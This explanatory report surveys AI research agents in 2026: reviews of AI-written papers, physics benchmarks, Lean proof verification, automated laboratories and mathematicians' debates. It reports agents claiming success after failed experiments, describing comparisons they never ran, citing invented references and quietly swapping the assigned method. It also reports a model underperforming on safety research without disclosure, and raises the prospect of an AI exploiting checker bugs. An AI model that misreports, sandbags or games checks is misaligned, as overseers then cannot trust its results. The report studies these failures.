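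The human reviewers of FARS could also see the code, logs and raw results. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers, 55 of whom wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. No review gave a score above 6, the threshold for acceptance. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of these had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with at least two reviews. The papers scored higher on presentation (2.46 out of 4) than on contribution (2.00).

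Reviewers also reported integrity problems in 39 papers, or 28% of those reviewed. They were told to look for faults such as invented citations, results that the files did not support, and described methods that were missing from the code. Such problems were reported in 43.5% of reviews that gave a paper 0 and 2% of those that gave it 6.

These scores are not strictly comparable with ICLR's. The volunteers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they used a different scoring scale and a form adapted to short papers. Two of the listed reviewers also co-wrote the FARS study, which would more likely raise the scores than lower them. Even so, the volunteers rated FARS papers almost two points below ICLR's rejected papers, while the AI reviewer rated them less than a third of a point below.

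### Papers that do not match their experiments

Zhang and colleagues also had three general-purpose coding agents write 117 papers across computer science, for about $9 each. The AI reviewer gave Claude Code an average of 5.45, slightly above its estimated average for a human ICLR submission (5.42). But when other AI reviewers could see the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points. The researchers then compared the papers with the files themselves:

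| Agent | Manuscript-only AI score | Paper contradicts its own files | Fake or faulty references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

OpenAI's Codex wrote by far the most honest papers of the three, yet the reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored them half a point below Claude Code's, perhaps because Codex often presented its work as a small pilot study. Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sometimes reported comparisons it had never run. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Codex's scores did not improve when they gave it eight newer processors instead of one older one.

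A paper can also mislead even when every number in it matches the files. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* documents four faults of this kind in AI research systems. A system may choose a benchmark that suits its method, or a measure of success that makes its results look better. It may let information from the test data leak into training, so that the method appears to work better on new data than it does. Or it may run many versions of an experiment and report only the best one, which readers cannot detect from the finished paper alone.

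Old ideas can be hard to spot when a model describes them in new words. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. An automatic search like The AI Scientist's may miss such cases if the new description shares few terms with the original.

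### How projects go wrong

Finished papers do not show how many projects failed. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe all four of their attempts to have AI turn a machine learning idea into a finished paper with little human help. They used 2025 models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude for the experiments and writing. Three attempts failed during the experiments or when the system evaluated the results.

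In one of these, the agent was meant to combine a model of an uncertain environment with a particular tree-search planning method. When training hit time limits with only 1% of its steps complete, the agent replaced the planning method with a simpler, more familiar one. The new code might have run, but it would not have tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and it affected all three failed projects. The models also used outdated software despite instructions not to, lost track of earlier decisions, reported success after experiments that had plainly failed, and designed weak experiments because they lacked scientific taste and knowledge of the field.

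The fourth attempt produced a paper on why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety rules can fail. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it and 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. People had helped choose the idea, stopped most of the failing experiments, and edited the paper twice, partly to tone down its claims. One of the conference's three AI reviewers gave it a 6, the paper's highest score, and found no significant weaknesses. The human reviewer gave it a 4 and listed several.

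Kirgis and colleagues tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, in what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions and gave an agent six days to answer each one, with $3,000 for model use and a further allowance for computing. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original submissions gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

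The agent chose research directions much like the authors' own. It then tested them on small datasets, some synthetic, and presented weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, though it used less than half of its budget for model use.

The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agent responded mostly by adding caveats instead of designing a better study. Better AI reviews might not have helped much in these projects, because the agent could not make good use of the ones it had.

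The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two projects is also a small sample. But a second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

*Into the Unknown* tests newer models on more projects. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and set conditions for a good follow-up. Nine agents received the original papers, code, data and conditions, with no time limit. None of their 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. Failing a single item was enough to fail the check, so those 114 papers did not necessarily all contain invented results. Still, the most common faults were serious, such as claims about work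 that the agent had never done.

GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own papers.

A model can produce a poor result even when it is able to do better. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

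### From a calculation to a project

The same model does extremely well when someone else has defined the problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists, with answers that were easy to check but hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. Without internet access it still solved 46. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. No other model solved the one problem it missed, which was to find the equation behind a given curve.

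Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of the details. One problem adapts a published calculation about a type of black hole from five dimensions to four. A solver has to find the paper, change the equations correctly, and solve them numerically without making errors at the end points, where the equations break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days. They call such problems "turn-the-crank" because known techniques are enough to extend an existing result.

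Much of the research is done by the time a physicist can write down such a problem. Somebody has already found a question worth asking, turned it into a calculation, and made sure it has an answer. In an open project, the researcher has to do all of this, and also notice when an approach is failing and decide when the evidence is good enough.

You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, tested something much closer to that. Forty-two physicists turned their own past projects into 56 tasks. Each project had originally taken at least two weeks of work. The agent gets a brief like the one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, then has ten hours to study the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and also meet the requirements that the physicist considers essential, which an AI judge checks. Five models took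 both tests:

| Model | Calculations solved (TheoPhysEval) | Projects passed (FrontierPhysics) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 3.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 4.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash solved two-thirds of the calculations but passed none of the projects, so skill at calculating is a poor guide to how a model will handle a whole study. The AI judge's standards explain only part of the gap, since GPT-6 Astra got all the numbers right in 39% of its attempts at the projects, still far below 98%.

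Errors that build up over many steps cannot easily explain the gap either. If a project were a chain of calculations, each with a 98% chance of success, it would take about 72 of them to bring the overall chance down to 23%. The physicists who read GPT-6 Astra's attempts found that most failures had other causes. Of 143 failed attempts, some with more than one fault, 48% involved reasoning that was not rigorous enough, 34% poor physical intuition, and 27% problems with the literature. In a typical failure of rigour, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake. Agents with poor intuition might understand every source of error in an experiment but fail to identify which one mattered most.

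The physicists also found nine attempts that the graders had wrongly failed, too few to change the overall result. Chandra and colleagues describe similar weaknesses from their own experience. They say that when a problem proves too hard, a good physicist often finds a simpler one that is just as interesting, and that current agents are not good at this. They acknowledge that they cannot quantify this and that other researchers' experiences may differ.

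Scores on whole projects are rising quickly. In the test by You and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was new in July 2026, passed 7.1% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, passed 23.2%. The pass rate rose from 9.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 27.4% for Opus 5.5.

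## Why checking sets the pace: proofs, laboratories and clinical trials

An AI agent that checks its own physics work can repeat its mistakes. In mathematics, a separate program can check a proof without sharing the assumptions of the model that wrote it. This is a large part of why automation has gone furthest in mathematics.

When checking is fast, a system can succeed even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000. If the attempts are independent, 5,000 of them give it a 99% chance of finding at least one, and the checker rejects the invalid ones. Drug Discovery Online (2025) points out that a single laboratory test can take weeks. At three weeks each, 5,000 tests in a row would take almost 290 years, and running them side by side requires a large robotic laboratory. Developers also use the results of fast checks as rewards when they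 train models.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, counts only nine that test their ideas and use the results to form new ones. In seven of them, the test was a mechanical check or whether a program ran correctly. Another was supported only by its authors' own claims. Only the ninth, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, had been externally validated by physical experiments. The count depends on which systems the survey covered, since the robot scientist Adam had also worked in such cycles by 2009.

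### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians write formal proofs in languages such as Lean, which dates from 2013. No mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this the "trust bottleneck", and Lean helps with it. A proof for human readers skips obvious steps and cites earlier work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a Lean proof must include every step, and that much of the earlier work does not yet exist in a form Lean can use. Most of what does exist is in Mathlib, a library that human experts have carefully checked.

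A person or an AI writes the statement of a theorem in Lean, then the proof. Lean translates the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on where the proof came from or why anyone thought of it.

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recommends running important proofs through several checkers written by different programmers, because the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He built a checker called con-leche, and it comes with a formal proof that it never accepts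 a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

Until recently, rewriting a human proof in Lean was the slow part of checking it. Mathematicians expected this to take years for Fermat's Last Theorem, but Claude did it in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Very long proofs still need powerful hardware. The mathematician who checked Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026).

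### What the check leaves to people

The kernel does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but leaves out the word "positive". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

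The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose someone required *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive whole numbers smaller than 1. No such numbers exist, so the statement would be trivially true. Lean would accept the proof, even though it would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

An expert can read a two-line statement and spot these mistakes, but some statements are far longer. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly AI-generated, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but much weaker against mistakes that would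 make it too easy to prove.

Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem. Papers without Lean code carry more risk, and three of them have since been retracted over a sign error.

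### Four proofs from 2026

OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It says that, unless P = NP, no fast method can distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that this means it is hard, for many optimisation problems, to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. The proof came with a Lean certificate, which mattered a great deal because hardly anyone understood the argument when it came out. *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof.

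The Exponential Time Hypothesis fell on 26 October, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released refutations. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three of them each. The hypothesis said that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(*cn*) steps. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs a number of steps whose exponent grows like

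*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

Divided by *n*, this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any constant *c*.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than its paper. The Lean bound is only slightly weaker, and it still refutes the hypothesis. The article also quotes Anthropic's statement that AI models, not a mechanical check, compared the company's Lean proof with the printed one. That is a reason for caution about details of the printed paper, but not about the theorem that Lean checked. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted their own, simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another a month later.

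The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line. Its truth sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Apart from a four-page note, it consisted entirely of Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. No person has read all of it, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

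The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The statement was already in Mathlib, where number theorists had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, including con-leche, then accepted the proof itself. A separate check at the University of Waterloo, described in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, which also passed. A human-readable account is taking much longer. Rubinstein's draft runs to 265 pages and still takes 13 of the steps on trust.

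On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces. A Hilbert space generalises ordinary space, often to infinitely many dimensions, while keeping lengths and angles. A bounded linear operator moves the points of such a space without stretching any distance by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long and that the machine check succeeded.

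Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces. They took particular care over this because mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class that has lengths but not necessarily angles. A proof about Banach spaces would have passed every mechanical check without settling the problem.

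### Slow, costly and partial feedback

No program can check whether a drug works the way a kernel checks a proof. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, compare mathematics, where a program can test candidate solutions at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". Laboratories have confirmed biomedical findings from several AI systems, but evidence that such systems can then revise their hypotheses and test them again is still often anecdotal.

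Zitnik and colleagues describe feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy. Because it is sparse, a system has few results to learn from when working out which of its ideas were good. Because it is delayed, the system has to keep track of its reasoning for days or months, and may have to choose its next experiment before the last one has finished. Because it is noisy, an experiment can support a false hypothesis or count against a true one.

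Suppose a test gives the right result 80% of the time and a hypothesis starts with an even chance of being true. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by four (0.8/0.2). One positive result raises the probability to 80%, two raise it to 94%, and it takes four to pass 99%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but tests on cells that differ from a patient's in some important way could give the same wrong result every time.

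Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists choose the experiments. AI would continuously review the hypotheses against new results and keep a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it.

### Laboratories that run themselves

King reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for a robotic laboratory that also chooses its experiments and interprets the results, so that each round determines the next. He traces the idea to Adam's successor, Eve, which screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery.

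The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, works this way with new materials. Robots mix and bake powders, scan the products with X-rays and pass the results to an AI agent that proposes the next round. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still decide what to investigate, and a graduate student gets a message when a rack jams at night.

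In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later needed a correction. The robots had greatly sped up the production and measurement of samples, but not the work of establishing what the measurements meant.

Autonomous experiments work best when the goal is something a laboratory can measure directly. OpenAI connected an agent to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. After more than 36,000 reactions over several rounds, the agent had cut the cost by 40% compared with a published benchmark. The laboratory could measure cost per gram, so the agent could learn from each round much as a programmer learns from running code. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, which builds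 AI for scientific reasoning, doubts that more experiments are enough for the biggest discoveries, because most of those came from connecting separate areas of a field.

Other laboratories are at an earlier stage. Argonne National Laboratory's *Inside Argonne's push toward autonomous scientific discovery* describes the lab's progress as small steps, and one Argonne director thinks humanoid robots that carry out experiments might be 10 to 15 years away. Much laboratory work involves switching between instruments and changing plans halfway through, which is harder to automate than repeating one procedure.

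### From a protein to a patient

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, which usually requires specialised models. Proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to five targets, though specialised models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News. That rate is useful when a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one that bound (1 − 0.89²⁰).

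But binding is only an early hurdle for a drug. The protein must also reach the right tissue, change the course of the disease and do no serious harm. Computers cannot yet predict these things well enough to replace tests in people.

Rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug from Insilico Medicine for scarring of the lungs, is much further along. On 9 September 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. AI can help plan such a trial and analyse the data, but patients still have to take the drug for long enough for researchers to see whether it helps.

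The earlier stages have a similar imbalance. Chemists design a molecule, make it, test it and use the result to design the next one. Ryu writes in *Toward Accelerating the Entire Design–Make–Test Cycle with AI* that AI has made the design step faster by orders of magnitude, while making and testing remain slow. A typical small-molecule drug programme completes 10 to 15 cycles a year, or one every three and a half to five weeks. If designing took one week of a four-week cycle, an AI that did it instantly would shorten the cycle to three weeks.

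### How much faster a whole project can go

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the overall speed-up. Let *p* be the share of a project's original time that goes on work AI takes over, and *s* the number of times faster AI does that work. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) for the unchanged part and *p*/*s* for the rest. The project as a whole becomes *S* times faster, where

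*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 60% of a project's time goes to laboratory and clinical work that AI doesn't speed up, *p* is 0.4. However fast AI does the rest, *S* cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The table shows how the limit changes with *p*.

| Share of time automated (*p*) | AI 2 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
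| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

In the first row, making AI's share of the work 100 times faster instead of 10 times hardly matters. In the last row, the same change makes the whole project more than five times faster. Better models therefore help most in fields that are already almost fully automated, which fits the sudden progress in mathematics. The drug company Roche reported in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster. If that means it took a quarter less time, *S* was 1.33, the same as if AI had done half of the work twice as fast.

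### Whether the slow part has to stay slow

The limit of 1.67 assumes that AI leaves the bench and clinic work exactly as it was. If AI also reduces that work to a fraction *k* of its original length, the formula becomes

*S* = 1 / (*k*(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If *p* is 0.4 and the automated part takes no time, halving the slow work raises the limit to 3.3, and cutting it by nine-tenths raises it to 16.7. So the limit depends heavily on how far prediction, robots and better-chosen experiments can reduce *k*.

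Robots shorten only bench work. Suppose the 60% consists of 20% bench work and 40% clinical work. If AI did everything else instantly and robots made the bench work 100 times faster, as at the A-Lab, the project would still be only about 2.5 times faster, because the clinical work would take as long as before.

Prediction and simulation can save more by removing bad candidates before anyone tests them. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, complains that "we fail 90 percent of the time". At that rate, one success takes ten attempts on average. A model that doubled the success rate would halve that number. Ringeisen thinks this requires better data on human disease. He also thinks researchers short of money will be tempted to train AI on whatever data already exist, and points out that AlphaFold learned from a large, carefully curated dataset.

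The choice of the next experiment also matters. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 hypotheses is true. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average, but if each test could rule out half of those that remained, ten would be enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Real experiments are noisier and rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, but choosing them well could still save many tests. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) argues that choosing informative experiments is now the bottleneck, and describes software that stops and requests help when none of the available hypotheses fits the data. Without such a rule, a system could narrow 1,024 wrong hypotheses down to one and report it as a discovery.

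Running fewer experiments does not always produce a faster result. The ten tests in that example have to happen one after another, so at three weeks each they would take 30 weeks. A laboratory that could test all 1,024 hypotheses at once would finish in three weeks at about 100 times the cost, though each test would still take just as long. Recursion, a company that uses plates with 1,536 wells and can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, works on something like this scale.

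### Delays set by biology and delays set by rules

Some delays are physical, and faster computers do not shorten them. Cells take time to divide, and when a disease worsens over years, researchers cannot tell within a week whether a drug has slowed it. Trials for the lung scarring that rentosertib treats commonly track each patient's breathing for about a year.

Finding enough patients also takes time, but the number needed depends partly on how well the drug works. The number needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to (variation between patients / size of the effect)². A drug with twice the effect therefore needs only a quarter as many patients. AI could speed up trials considerably by finding more effective drugs or identifying the patients most likely to benefit, even though each patient would still need the same follow-up.

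Other delays come from institutions. Ethics committees must approve a trial, hospitals must sign contracts, and regulators must review the results. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard new-drug application about ten months after accepting it, and on a priority application within six months. Governments could shorten these delays by hiring more reviewers or letting AI do some of the checking.

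Regulators also decide what counts as evidence. If they accept a change in a blood test or a scan instead of longer survival, a trial can finish much sooner. But these measures can mislead, and Moskowitz's *The Immortal Killifish Problem* describes a case where one did. Doctors used to give heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of them were more likely to die. In a trial called CAST, two of the drugs suppressed the heartbeats as intended, but after an average of ten months, 43 patients on the drugs had died of heart-rhythm problems, compared with 16 on placebo.

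Moskowitz does not conclude that researchers should give up such measures, since testing every treatment against survival would be impossibly slow. An AI system that searches for drugs also needs quick measures, but it is very good at finding candidates that improve the measure without helping the patient. Such a mistake wastes some laboratory time if someone discovers it early in a project, but it can harm many patients if no one discovers it until after approval.

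## Who chooses the questions and who understands the answers

Automation has gone furthest in mathematics, so that field is the clearest test of what people still do once machines produce the results. Mathematicians have spent much of 2026 arguing about what is left of their job.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the grief, confusion and fear that followed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the company Axiom, spoke to some 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley. He warned the students that they might be graduating into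 a profession that no longer existed and told them, "You need to brace." They responded angrily, and he could not get through a slide without more questions.

Ben Green and Jon Keating, both of Oxford, convened a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October to discuss how mathematicians should respond to AI. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* describes a packed lecture hall and more than 750 people online. Green opened by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat". The meeting covered human understanding, publishing, professional recognition and the effect of automated proofs on research culture, according to Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a blog post about the Society's summary. Most of these worries would remain even if every machine proof were correct.

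### What a theorem was for

The geometer William Thurston wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he recalled proving many results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject. Plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers had done little to help others think about them as he did. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into giving others the background they needed to join in. AI could now drive people away from many fields, as Thurston's early work drove them away from foliations.

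In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) takes Thurston's sentence as a motto and supports it with a story from his career as a mathematician. He considers Theorem 0.5, from an old preprint, his second-best result. As soon as he thought of it, he knew that it was true and that the proof would be straightforward, and the exact statement was easy to write down. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book, but Bessis owes his standing in the profession to solving a famous conjecture with the help of one of them.

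Bessis calls the formal system of axioms and deductions "official math", and the intuition that guides it "secret math". He jokes that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn no points, explaining other people's work loses points, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. AI could therefore destroy this system of rewards while barely affecting the part of mathematics he values most. His example is persuasive about where the difficulty lay in that case, though he concedes that research is not always like that. The example is not evidence that machines cannot invent good definitions.

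There was a practical reason to reward theorems. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something new and interesting, because other people have already tried the problem and cared about the answer. A new definition has no such test. Once machines solve open problems easily, a solution no longer shows that a person has had an insight. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", according to *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft vision for mathematics in the Netherlands.

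In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu explains that Tao also divides work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion. Digestion, which means making the result understandable, still depends much more on people than the other two do. Mathematicians and physicists have digested difficult work very well in the past. Windows on Theory notes that general relativity and quantum mechanics rest on centuries of work by brilliant people, yet universities routinely teach them to undergraduates.

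Machines can do part of this work too. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is only five pages long, and a model can explain a difficult step as often as a reader asks. But the reader still has to follow the explanation. A speaker at a Stanford symposium, quoted in The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*, thought people might soon outsource thinking but said, "You have to do the understanding for yourself." That is true almost by definition, so people who want to understand mathematics will have to make an effort, though they may not be paid for it.

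### From owning theorems to explaining them

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both at MIT, propose in *Mathematics of the Future* that the profession change what it rewards. They describe mathematics as having an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who proved what first and on lists of publications. Bessis gives an example of how this can do harm. He once announced a theorem in a remark at the bottom of his last slide and never wrote out the proof. He later realised that claiming the result had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up.

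Language models can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no help, so Etingof and Gerovitch think papers alone should no longer count as decisive evidence of ability. They would judge job candidates more by talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, and would use similar methods in graduate education. Mathematicians would spend more time interpreting what AI produces, repairing and formalising the existing literature, and finding better ways to explain it. Etingof and Gerovitch also outline research laboratories where people think together and check AI output carefully. Mathematicians who prefer not to use AI would still have a place.

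An hour of questions at a blackboard is a good test of whether a candidate understands a paper, but it takes a lot of examiners' time. A department that gave each of 300 applicants an hour with three examiners would need 900 hours of examiners' time. Most departments would probably still use papers to draw up a shortlist, so applicants would still need to produce them. Examiners also know who they are questioning and may favour people who are quick, confident or fluent in English.

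Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect that mathematicians will still have jobs. Donors have endowed some posts specifically for mathematics, universities change slowly, and students like human teachers. These reasons explain why posts may survive but don't show that society should want them. A better reason is that mathematics exists partly to expand what people know and understand, so people need to formulate and rank its questions even if they contribute little to the proofs. Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually become better than people at ranking questions too.

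### Deciding which mathematics matters

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that mathematicians used to avoid arguing openly about what was important because they could say that a result advanced a well-known goal or overcame a notorious obstacle. Now that machines can overcome such obstacles on demand, deciding what counts as good research becomes a central part of the work.

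In Braverman's view, theorems get their importance from the value that people give them, since all theorems are equally true and most have no direct practical use. Braverman therefore argues that mathematicians are doing their job when they stop prizing what machines have just learned to do, though outsiders accuse them of moving the goalposts. Similarly, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating if they lowered their valuations of gold the day someone discovered how to make it.

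An older defence of human mathematics relied on people staying ahead of computers. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who wrote in 2014 that his colleagues had kept in front of computers "like action heroes outracing a fireball" and would reclassify whatever machines took over as computation. The proofs of 2026 have made staying ahead much harder. Braverman's argument does not depend on people staying ahead, even at proposing good questions. AI can help people explore and evaluate mathematics, he writes, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*".

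It is less clear who "us" includes. Braverman estimates that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians. The public pays for much of their work, and even if importance depends on human values, they are not obviously the right people to decide what is important. AI companies also have a growing say. When OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems, the choice of list helped determine which parts of mathematics moved forward. Etingof and Gerovitch warn that these companies' business interests do not necessarily match the interests of mathematicians.

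### What researchers at AI companies hand over

AI companies have begun to measure how much work their own researchers delegate to machines. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, which includes support staff. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the humans worked. In October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day reviewing that work would have about 84 minutes for each agent workday.

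OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to do, through building and running experiments, to communicating results. In January most of the output was code. By August the agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more experiments, but high-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of their output.

This measure may well understate how much agents influence decisions. Abandoning a line of research takes one sentence, while pursuing it may take thousands of lines of code, so planning would be a small share of the output even if agents did all of it. Agents that analyse results also affect what people decide to do next. OpenAI's description of who does what is more informative. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

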